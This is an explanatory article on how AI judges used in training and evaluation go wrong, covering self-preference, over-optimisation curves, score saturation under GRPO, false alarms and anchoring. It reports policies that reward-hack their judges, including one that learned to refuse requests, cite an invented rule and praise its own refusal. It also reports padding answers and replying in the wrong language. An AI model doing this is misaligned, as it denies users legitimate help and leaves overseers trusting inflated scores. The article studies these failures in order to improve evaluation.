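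All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. Even a fair judge would probably do this to some extent, because a capable judge resembles other capable models. But the correlation remained, at between 0.35 and 0.65, after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

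The study doesn't prove that similarity causes the generosity. A stronger model's wrong answers might be better argued, which would convince even a judge that didn't share the mistake. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do well. The practical result for a frozen judge is much the same under either explanation.

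Similarity between models matters more when a developer tries to fix the problem by adding a second judge. In a comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A panel of strong judges may therefore miss the same errors.

### Does a more capable judge help?

A stronger judge helps. In Singh and colleagues' tests on stronger models' outputs, the untrained 24-billion-parameter model scored 38.0%, while the two 8-billion-parameter models scored 27.8% and 29.1%. With the combined recipe and training on weaker outputs, the larger judge scored 65.2% even after its loss of 6.2 points, while the smaller ones scored 55.3% and 53.3%.

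Goel and colleagues found the same advantage in their judges. With similarity held constant, each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a model's score by 0.5 points when Qwen2.5-7B was the judge and by about 1 point when Qwen2.5-72B was. Similarity generally had a larger effect on small judges' scores, but it affected the scores of all nine judges. So a developer who starts with a judge well ahead of the policy can improve the policy further before the judge's mistakes become serious. The judge's lead shrinks during iterated training, because the policy keeps improving and a frozen judge does not.

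More capable judges still seem to show self-preference, the tendency to favour their own outputs. This is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answer when that answer is in fact better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing only answers of equal quality. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday requests and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score each one. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

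Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included one of its own answers, in both orders. The researchers recorded how often the model picked its own answer both times and subtracted a baseline, which was how often it picked a preselected answer both times when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of the equal pairs, against a baseline of 43%, which is a self-preference of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%, which is a self-preference of −23 points. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' significantly, and three showed no significant bias.

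Yang and colleagues report that greater capability was often unrelated to lower self-preference, and sometimes came with higher self-preference. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a self-preference of 23 points, compared with 2 for an earlier DeepSeek-V3. A low score can also result from inconsistent judging. Llama-3.2-3B scored close to zero, but it so rarely picked the same answer after the order was swapped that it could hardly have shown a preference for anything.

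The weak point is the definition of equal quality. The two scoring models' rankings of answers correlated only moderately, at 0.66, and human experts' groupings matched the automatic ones in about 80% of cases chosen to be close. One answer must be better in some of the "equal" pairs, and a judge that chose it would look biased. This could easily account for a bias of a few points, but probably not one of 31 points.

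A judge's self-preference can extend to related models, which matters because developers often take the policy and the judge from the same family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined judges that handle images as well as text. In nine of the twelve pairings of a Qwen-based judge with a different Qwen-based model, the judge favored the related model.

A constant preference of this kind would barely distort measured progress, because it cancels when scores are compared between rounds. The preference would inflate measured progress only if the policy came to resemble the judge more during training. Training on the judge's grades could plausibly have that effect, but these studies compared finished models and did not follow one through training.

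### When training finds the judge's errors

None of the models in those experiments had learned from the judge that graded them. In iterated AI feedback, the policy does learn from its judge, and it has thousands of chances to learn what that judge overrates. Over-optimisation is training on a judge's scores past the point where true quality stops rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which requires the true reward to fall as the judge's score rises further.

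Random error of the kind in the opening calculation can't make quality fall. As long as quality varies, a higher score still predicts higher quality, so selecting on a noisy score wastes effort but doesn't make the outputs worse. Quality falls only if the judge rewards something that lowers it. Suppose an extra paragraph of padding raises the score by 0.5 and lowers quality by 0.2. Early in training, the policy can raise its score more by correcting factual errors. Once the facts are right, padding may be the easiest way left to raise the score, and quality then starts to decline.

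Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in 2022. Human ratings for so many outputs would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's outputs.

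They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy's weights alone. Reinforcement learning changes the weights. To plot the results, the researchers needed a measure of how far each method had moved from the original policy. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new policies give to the same outputs, and took its square root, $d$. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed two curves:

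$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ describes how strongly the judge's errors lower the result. Their values depend on the method and the reward model. In the first curve, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting point at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would be at a distance of 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of roughly 1,400 outputs. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting point at about 2.7 times that distance. The small reward model's own score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would not see that quality had peaked.

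The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula fits less well at the very start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Both formulas come from experiments on GPT-3 models that used another reward model as the gold standard, so their constants don't carry over to current systems. The general shape has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. But a simple quadratic curve in $d$ fitted those results about equally well, so the exact formula may not be special.

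Larger reward models and more training data both raised the peak gold score, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the original policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked like stopping training early. The policy moved away more slowly, but its gold score at any given distance was no better than without the penalty.

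One of their comparisons helps to separate the effect of better outputs from the effect of training against the judge. They optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small reward model. The larger policy wrote better outputs from the start and gained less from training. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller policy's, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was nearly the same for both. In this experiment, the judge's error grew with the amount of optimisation against it, and hardly at all with the quality of the policy. The experiment covered only two sizes of policy, both far weaker than current ones.

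### Language-model judges go the same way

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with modern language models. Their gold standard was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models of several sizes to reproduce its scores, then froze those models and used them as judges to train three policies.

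With the judges that gave a score immediately, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold standard rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a penalty for moving away from the original policy prevented the fall.

In ordinary testing on answers written by other models, the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold standard was 87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Giving it a rubric for each request raised this to 89.7, yet the policy it trained still over-optimised. The judge became unreliable on outputs that training had fitted to it, even though it was accurate on outputs that nobody had selected with its scores. A developer who tests a judge only on a standard collection of answers will miss this problem.

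Other judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. These seemed to solve the problem, but a policy trained with a reasoning judge of only 4 billion parameters learned a trick that earned high scores from the gold standard. It refused requests, cited an invented rule against answering them, and added a note praising the refusal. The researchers found this in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. The policy's gold-standard scores had kept rising during training, with a sharp rise after 700 to 1,000 steps. The gold standard still gave these outputs high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick.

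The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in the training. The policy, a small Llama model, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons in a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. So a policy can learn to exploit a weakness that several judges share, as Goel and colleagues' results on similar mistakes would suggest. In experiments like these, a rising gold score is convincing only if people have looked at the outputs or the gold standard can check the answers some other way. This doubt does not apply to the results for judges that didn't reason, because the gold score fell in those cases.

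### Errors at the top of the scale matter most

A judge can make mistakes anywhere on the scale, but those about the best outputs do the most damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show why mathematically. Suppose training maximises the judge's score minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy, and $\lambda$ is the weight of that penalty. The ideal result multiplies the original probability of each output by $e^{s/\lambda}$, where $s$ is its score. If the original outputs' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the trained policy's average quality is

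$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(s)\, e^{s/\lambda}\, ds}{\int_0^1 e^{s/\lambda}\, ds}$$

where $q(s)$ is the true quality of outputs that score $s$. This is a weighted average, and the weights grow exponentially with the score. With a strong penalty of $\lambda = 1$, outputs with scores in the top tenth of the range make up about 15% of what the trained policy writes. With a weak penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, they make up 63%. The harder a developer trains, the more the result depends on whether the judge can tell an excellent output from one that only looks excellent.

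Zhang and colleagues calculated how different patterns of judging error would affect the policy being trained. If the judge ranks the best outputs in reverse order, the policy does well at first and collapses under further training, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If the judge ranks the top 10% correctly and misjudges everything below, the policy still comes close to the best possible result once training has moved it a moderate distance from its starting point. The calculation assumes that outputs of equal true quality always receive the same score. Real judges aren't that consistent, but the greater weight on the top outputs doesn't depend on this assumption.

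Judges seem to be least reliable on answers from stronger models, where they matter most. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote a yes-or-no rubric for each of a large set of prompts, and a smaller model applied the rubrics to pairs of answers. The rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's choice of the better answer in 66.2% of pairs from a basic version of Qwen3-8B, but in only 40.3% of pairs from the more capable finished version. Ties counted as errors, and two good answers can easily meet all the same criteria, so the 40.3% figure does not mean the rubrics did worse than guessing.

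When the researchers had GPT-4.1 revise each rubric by comparing pairs of very good answers, agreement on the stronger pairs rose to 49.2% after four comparisons. Training with the revised rubrics also produced better policies. On medical questions, the resulting policy had a 31.4% win rate against the finished Qwen3-8B, compared with 21.7% for the policy trained with the original rubrics. The win rate reached 34.4% when the comparisons drew on a wider range of strong models.

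Over longer training on medical and financial questions, policies trained on the original rubrics improved briefly and then got rapidly worse. Rubrics revised using several varied comparisons delayed the decline until late in training but did not prevent it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided the wins, so flaws it overlooks could have skewed the win rates. But scores on two separate benchmarks with expert-written criteria, one for health and one for finance, rose and fell in the same way.

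## What happens when almost every output passes?

When a judge gives almost every output a top score, the effect on training depends on how the algorithm uses the scores. One common algorithm uses only the differences between them.

### From scores to advantages

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that grades on a curve. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge scores each one, and the algorithm calculates each answer's advantage:

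$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers, and std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, and a larger advantage in either direction causes a larger change. Three groups of eight answers show what happens when scores are near the top of a ten-point scale.

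| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 6 | 1.22 | +1.63 for the best, −1.63 for the worst |
| Seven 10s and a 9 | 9.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 for each 10, −2.65 for the 9 |
| Eight 10s | 10 | 0 | 0 for all |

In the first group, a small grading error does little harm. If the judge gave the best answer 7 instead of 8, its advantage would fall from 1.63 to 1.07, and training would still reinforce it. In the second group, the whole update depends on one point. The answer that scored 9 has the largest advantage in the table, in absolute value, but if the judge had given it a 10 like the others, the group would have had no effect on the policy.

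Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. If the odd answer had scored 2 instead of 9, all eight advantages would be unchanged. Training therefore pushes as hard against an answer that lost a point by chance as against one that is really bad. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of machine translation, left out the division when training its own judge. Without it, the 9 would have an advantage of −0.875, less than half the size of the −2 for the worst answer in the first group. If all eight scores were equal, the advantages would still be zero and the policy would learn nothing from them.

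Because the mean is subtracted, adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, as Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Correct Is Not Enough*. If a judge overrated everything by 2 points, the first group's scores would become 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, and the policy would learn the same thing from them. The inflation would still mislead a developer who watched the average score.

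That holds only until the scores reach the top of the scale. If the judge became 4 points too generous, the first group's scores would be 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10. The best answer and the two that used to score 6 would all have an advantage of 0.71, so training would reinforce average answers as strongly as the best one.

As pass rates rise, pass-or-fail grading soon gives every answer in many groups the same grade. If each answer in a group of eight independently has a 90% chance of passing, all eight pass in 43% of groups. At 99%, all eight pass in 92% of groups. The developer pays for the answers and grades in those groups but gets no training signal from them. The missing signal is a serious loss if the answers still differ in quality and the judge no longer detects the differences, but no loss if they are equally good.

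### How often do judges give full marks?

AI judges often give full marks to translations that people can tell apart. Yang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on seven sets of translations, with two to four translations of each source text. Each judge scored every translation separately and, in another run, scored all the translations of a text together. The researchers checked how often the scores put two translations in the right order, which was based mostly on human ratings. Random guessing would have got about 40% of the pairs right.

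| | Scored separately | Scored together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: share given the top score | 28–64% | 22–40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: pairs ordered correctly | 56% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1: share given the top score | 19–47% | 3–13% |
| DeepSeek-R1: pairs ordered correctly | 52% | 68% |

The ranges cover the seven sets, and the accuracy figures are averages over six of them. The biggest gain came on Chinese and English texts full of idioms and slang, where a mistranslated idiom can read well until it is compared with a correct translation. The judge had to rank an expert's translation above a weaker model's. Gemini did so 51% of the time when it scored the two separately and 89% when it was given them together.

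Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted ties. A tie was an error unless the two translations were truly equal, so a judge got no credit for giving the top score to two translations of different quality. Yang and colleagues also made sure that each group with human ratings included the best-rated and worst-rated translations available, which favors any method that spreads its scores. The results show that judging translations as a group finds real differences that scoring them one at a time misses, but they provide less evidence about whether it also finds false differences between equally good translations. Tripathi's study and other studies of pairwise judging suggest that it might.

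Yang and colleagues then built two judges from the same 7-billion-parameter model, one that scored translations separately and one that scored them in groups, and trained a translation policy with each. Rewards from the separate scorer rose close to the maximum early in training. Rewards from the group scorer rose more slowly and kept varying below the maximum.

The near-perfect rewards were badly wrong. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the finished policies using human translations as a reference. On translations from English into seven other European languages, the policy trained with separate scores fell from 65.7 to 8.2 out of 100, while the one trained with group scores rose to 83.9. The first policy had become prone to answering in English even when the prompt asked for another language. On translations from Chinese into English, where English is the correct output, the same policy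 improved from 85.5 to 89.0.

Saturation can't fully explain this collapse. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, whose scores have no fixed maximum, produced a policy that also tended to answer in English, although its average score hardly changed. And a policy trained with BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares each translation with a human one, reached 82.0 even though BLEURT also scores translations separately. The judge's failure to penalise the wrong language probably caused most of the collapse. Saturation hid the problem, because when a judge gives almost every output full marks, its scores can't show that the outputs are getting worse.

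Group scores also have a weakness, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge. If all four translations are poor, the least bad one still comes first and training reinforces it. Under GRPO, scoring each translation separately would hardly do better, because subtracting the group's mean removes any sign that the whole group was poor. The choice between group and separate scores matters more for monitoring, because group scores, like Harvard's capped A's, can't show whether the whole group has improved.

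### A judge that stops contributing

Many developers combine a judge's score with a checked result, such as whether a program passes its tests. If the judge's score saturates, training continues, and the developer may not notice that the score no longer provides a signal.

Han and colleagues worked out this case and then observed it. In their setup, one model (the planner) writes out its reasoning about a problem, and a second, frozen model uses that reasoning to write the program or answer. The planner's reward is

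$$R = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,s\,u$$

where $V$ is 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it isn't, $s$ is the judge's score for the reasoning from 0 to 1, and $u$ is the increase in the second model's success rate when it sees the reasoning. The judge is there to separate sound reasoning from reasoning that happens to lead to a correct result.

Suppose the judge gives every piece of reasoning in a group the same score $c$. If $q$ is the success rate with the reasoning and $q_0$ the rate without it, the expected reward is

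$$0.5\,q + 0.5\,c\,(q - q_0) = 0.5(1 + c)\,q - 0.5\,c\,q_0$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given problem, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. This leaves $q$ multiplied by a positive constant, which ranks the answers exactly as their success rates do, so the judge no longer affects the ranking.

In one experiment, Han and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to grade a planner's work against a written rubric. The judge gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 samples from training, and its average score was 0.99. Yet the finished system solved only about half the problems on the coding benchmarks used to test it. The scores saturated because the judge was lenient, while the planner could still improve a great deal.

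The training results matched the algebra. With the saturated judge, the system solved 51.5% of the coding problems, compared with 52.3% when the reward used only correctness. That difference is too small to show that the judge did harm, but it clearly didn't help. When the researchers replaced it with a reward model trained to rank good reasoning above subtly damaged versions of it, the figure rose to 54.9%. The rubric covered much the same qualities in both cases, but the judge needed training, not just a prompt, to tell similar answers apart. Developers can also replace criteria that every output now meets, as a later section discusses.

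### Telling apart models that all get the right answer

If judges can tell translations apart by comparing them side by side, they may be able to tell whole models apart the same way. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this in an extreme case, where the judge is given only correct answers.

The researchers tried to predict the ability of 16 models, eight released in late 2025 and eight in early 2026, using older models of known ability. They used benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. In each field, they separated the problems that the three best older models had all solved from the harder ones that remained. They gave the judge only correct solutions to the easy problems, then checked its predictions against the new models' results on the hard ones.

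For absolute scoring, the judge read one solution at a time and rated the ability of the model behind it from 1 to 10. For pairwise scoring, it read two solutions to the same problem, in both orders, and chose the one it judged more likely to come from the more capable model. The researchers used comparisons among the older models to measure how often the judge preferred a model with a given lead in ability, then used those rates to convert its verdicts on the new models into numerical predictions.

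The average squared error was 0.26 for pairwise scoring and 1.01 for absolute scoring. It was 1.37 for a baseline that ignored the solutions and guessed that each new model was as good as the average older one. Pairwise predictions therefore typically missed by about 0.5 (the square root of 0.26), and absolute ones by about 1.0. For comparison, the weak gpt-oss-20b and the much stronger GLM-5.2 were 1.7 apart in science.

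One physics problem shows where the extra information came from. Both of those models answered it correctly, and the judge gave each solution a 6. When the judge saw the two together, it chose GLM-5.2's, whichever came first, because that solution derived a result that the other only recalled. But the derivation contained a false statement about the sum of two squares, which the judge missed every time.

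This is good enough to identify a stronger model, since stronger models tend to write out more rigorous derivations. It would be risky as a training reward, because a policy could learn to add derivations to answers that don't need them. The study also combined verdicts on up to 100 problems per field, each with seven or eight older models for comparison, but GRPO has to rank individual answers to one prompt, where a weak preference for the better answer is much less useful.

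The pairwise method also failed in several places:

- Its advantage over simple guessing was statistically clear only in coding and cybersecurity. In science and mathematics, where the researchers could repeat the test on models from earlier years, it did no better than guessing in four of ten periods.
- In early 2025, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared in the data, judges from the previous half-year underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 points. Hiding the long reasoning from the judge removed only about half of the squared error.
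- With a stricter definition of saturation, under which every older and newer model had to solve a problem, the pairwise error rose from 19% to 49% of the error from guessing. In science, it was worse than guessing.

The last result is the most relevant to a policy that keeps improving. Under the looser definition, some weaker models had failed some of the "easy" problems, so the remaining correct solutions included ones that a model had only just managed. With those problems removed, the solutions were harder to tell apart. Even under the strict definition, though, the error in coding was only 19% of the error from guessing. A long series of commands and corrections shows more about the model than a short answer to a science question does.

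Pairwise scoring is also more expensive, at $55 to $105 for each half-year of models, against $2 to $7 for absolute scoring. Running a tenth of the comparisons cost about $6 and was enough to beat guessing in coding and cybersecurity, so a developer with a small budget would often do better with a few comparisons than with many absolute scores.

### When most flags are false

A judge that only passes or fails outputs has a different problem once failures become rare. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are real failures. If $f$ is the true failure rate, $c$ the share of failures that the judge catches, and $a$ the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake,

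$$\text{precision} = \frac{fc}{fc + (1-f)a}$$

Suppose the judge catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs, and neither rate changes as the policy improves. The results for every 100,000 outputs are as follows.

| True failure rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |

Because real failures have become rarer, the judge's flags have gone from almost always right to almost always wrong, even though the judge is no stricter or less accurate than before. In Levari's experiments, by contrast, volunteers rejected more of the harmless cases only once their idea of a bad case had widened.

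The flag rate also barely reflects further progress. If the policy improves tenfold again, from 100 failures in 100,000 outputs to 10, the number of flags falls only from 1,094 to about 1,009. To keep precision at 50% when one output in a thousand fails, the judge would need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, about a tenth of its rate here.

In training, a false flag can do more damage than wasting someone's time. If a pass is graded 1 and a failure 0, a group of eight answers with one failure has the same advantages as the group with a single 9, so the flagged answer gets an advantage of −2.65. Random flags roughly cancel out over many prompts, but if the judge tends to flag a harmless feature, such as friendly encouragement, the policy will learn to avoid it.

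### Cleaning up the flags at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and pupils, ran into this problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's 21 AI judges, each of which looks for one kind of fault, such as false claims, excessive praise or mishandling of a pupil in distress. The judges' flags go to human analysts, who decide whether the product needs changing. The flags aren't used to train the model or block its replies.

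The company had 140,000 flags from a six-month period re-examined by a second AI model, which failed to confirm 94% of them. Separately, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a single day when the provider of one judge model upgraded it. The team had to spend time establishing that the answers hadn't got worse, so the drop clearly came from the change in the judge.

Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes. For most kinds of fault, they ran the same judge several times and flagged an answer only if every run failed it. They also chose the judge model separately for each kind of fault, and they softened most of the rubrics, for example by requiring a fault to be unambiguous or to dominate the whole answer.

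The judges graded 2,482 answers to invented classroom requests. The number of flags they raised fell from 4,002 to 88. Checks confirmed 24 of the old flags and 43 of the new ones as true failures, so precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%.

Running the judge repeatedly explains only part of the improvement. In an early test on three kinds of fault, requiring three failures in a row cut the number of flags by about 40%. If the false alarms had been random, nearly all would have disappeared. Most came back every time, which means the judge was applying the rubric consistently and the team disagreed with the result. The records of the work suggest that the rubric changes were the main cause, although the team didn't test each change separately.

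### Recalibration or a lower standard?

Recalibration would remove false alarms while still catching every answer that counted as a failure before, whereas a lower standard would let some of those failures pass. The two can be hard to tell apart, as the rule on excessive praise shows. Under the old version, the judge could fail an answer for three praising phrases close together, even if they accompanied specific and useful corrections. The new version requires at least five, and the praise must visibly crowd out the teaching. If the judge has to count sentence by sentence to reach five, it must pass the answer.

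The change corrects a mistake when an answer praises a pupil's correct points and then explains what to fix. But an answer with four empty compliments and a little useful advice could have failed before and can pass now. Whether it should pass depends on what MagicSchool wants from its product, and measuring the judge can't settle that.

Two results favour recalibration. The number of confirmed failures went up, which would be surprising if the team had only made the judges more lenient. The new judges also caught all 570 answers in a second test set, which the team had written to contain severe faults. The old judges had missed some, including about a quarter of the severe mathematical errors. The team also made some rubrics stricter, and the mathematics judge flagged slightly more answers than before.

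The evidence is much weaker for milder faults. The team removed borderline cases from the severe set, so catching every failure in that set shows nothing about how well borderline ones are caught. Of the 43 confirmed failures, 30 were cut-off or badly formatted answers, which are easier to recognise than poor teaching. The judge for shallow explanations went from flagging 55% of the test answers to flagging 0.1%. The team had designed most of the test to be borderline, so a fall that large is probably due partly to a change in the judge's standard.

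The precision figures also depend on the standard. Someone who accepts mild over-praise will count an old flag for it as a false alarm. Rohlfs and colleagues checked the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand, so the 0.6% and 48.9% aren't strictly comparable. They also chose the final settings using the same 2,482 answers they report results on, so the judges may produce more false alarms on new material.

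MagicSchool probably both removed a large number of plain mistakes and decided that some minor faults no longer deserved an analyst's attention. That decision is sensible for a small team with thousands of flags to read, but it would be worse for a training reward, because a policy could learn to stop just short of the new limit on empty praise.

The share of test answers that no judge flagged rose from 16% to 97%. The answers were identical in both tests, so the entire rise came from changes in the judges. To find out how much of it came from a lower standard, the team could ask people to grade a few hundred borderline answers by the old written rubrics, without telling them which judge had flagged each answer, and count how many real faults the new judges missed.

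## Do earlier drafts and scores in view change a judge's verdict?

A frozen judge can still grade an identical output higher or lower depending on context, because a language model computes each verdict from everything in its prompt. The prompt may include earlier drafts and their scores, or dozens of other outputs that the developer has grouped together to save money.

### Five rounds of editing an essay

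In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had language models edit 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model, the judge, scored the essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, details and style, gave an overall score, and suggested improvements. Another copy, the author, rewrote the essay using that feedback. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, counting the original. The models' weights did not change, so only the text in the prompts could carry information from one round to the next.

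The researchers compared three sets of scores for these essays. The first came from the judge in the loop, which saw earlier rounds. The second came from the same model using the same rubric, but it saw only one essay at a time and had no influence on the editing. The third came from human raters, three per version, who also used the same rubric. No rater saw two versions from the same sequence.

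With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Once editing began, the loop judge's scores rose well above the humans', and they stayed high in the last round, when the human scores fell. The judge that saw one essay at a time stayed close to the humans. Both judges had the same weights and rubric, so most of the inflation must have come from the loop judge's history of earlier drafts and scores, not from growing judge error. The human raters agreed with the loop judge only that grammar and punctuation kept improving. On the other qualities, they saw no further gains after the first round or saw the essays get worse.

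Pan and colleagues let the judge and the author each see either one or three earlier rounds, in all four combinations. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores clearly exceeded the humans', and by more with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant, even when the judge saw three rounds, so seeing earlier rounds did not seem enough by itself to inflate the scores. The researchers suspect that a judge and an author with the same model and context misread the rubric in the same way, so the author makes changes that the judge wrongly rewards. But with only 23 essays per combination, a real gap could easily have missed significance.

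The effect was weaker with GPT-4. GPT-4 still scored the middle drafts higher than the humans did, but the human scores rose again in the later rounds instead of falling.

Both models are now old, and the experiment can't show whether the drafts, the comments or the scores in the history caused the inflation. Researchers who repeat it with current models should also separate changes in the essay from changes in the judge. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) describes a design for this, in which researchers control the comments from other models and measure separately how those comments affect the revised answer and the judge's rating.

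### Showing the judge an earlier score

Anchoring is the pull of a number seen beforehand on a later estimate. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* by keeping the graded text fixed and varying only a short note in the judge's prompt. Eight models graded 20 answers of moderate to good quality, five each in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions, on a scale from 0 to 5 with 4 as the pass mark.

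Each judge graded every answer under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained no note. In the second, a note said that the answer was a revision. In the third, the note also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. The judges couldn't tell that the score was random. The researchers used only failing scores because passing answers wouldn't be revised in the workflow they had in mind.

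The experiment consisted of 192,000 calls, 100 for each combination at each of four randomness settings, and 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the condition that included an earlier score with the one that had no note.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4 |
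| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4 |

Seven of the eight judges scored the same answers lower after seeing a failing score. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose small change could be due to chance. The changes in pass rate for the two largest Llama models could also be due to chance. The effect was weakest for code review, one of the four types of task.

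It isn't clear that the value of the earlier score pulled the new scores down. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 without a note, 4.80 when told that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when also shown an earlier score. The average was nearly the same whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the drop seems to come more from being told that the text had failed before. On one of the summaries, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27.

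In a revision loop, this bias would hide progress. An answer that deserves 4.2 could get 3.8 because its previous draft failed, and be sent back for editing it doesn't need. The essay experiment found the opposite, perhaps because that judge also saw its own advice and a new draft that followed it. High earlier scores might also pull later ones up. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test scores above the pass mark, so their results can't show whether a 4.8 in one round would inflate the grade in the next.

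Changing the instructions did not reliably reduce the effect of earlier scores. In a test with GPT-4.1 on a single summary, an earlier failing score normally lowered the new score by 0.43 points. The drop grew to 0.63 when the judge had to reason through each criterion before scoring, and it was 0.46 with an instruction to ignore earlier scores.

The warning worked better on a practical task, in which GPT-4.1 checked marketing messages against a company's rules and people had supplied the correct labels. Without the warning, showing the judge a wrong earlier label on 219 messages reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the judge saw the wrong label. But on 222 other messages, which an older classifier had mislabelled, the warning reduced the effect of seeing the old label without removing it. With the warning, the judge corrected 29.7%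 of these mistakes when the old label was hidden and 22.5% when it was visible. Without the warning, it corrected 21.6% and 11.3%.

The safer remedy is to leave earlier scores out of the prompt, since the judge rarely needs them to grade the current draft. Some developers include scored examples to keep scoring consistent, as in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), but they choose those examples for that purpose.

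### Grading many outputs at once

A judge that isn't shown earlier drafts may still see other outputs in the same prompt. Grading 25 outputs in one prompt means paying for the instructions once instead of 25 times. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether this grouping affects the grades. Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters checked 2,000 social-media comments for harm, marked 2,000 short student answers and gave star ratings to 2,000 reviews. The models graded each item alone and in three random groupings of 25.

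Regrouping the same items changed 11% to 22% of the decisions on harm and student answers. Trivial edits, such as rewording the instruction, changed at most 8.4%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions after regrouping. Regrouping moved only 3% to 4% of reviews across the line between three and four stars, probably because it is usually obvious whether a reviewer was pleased.

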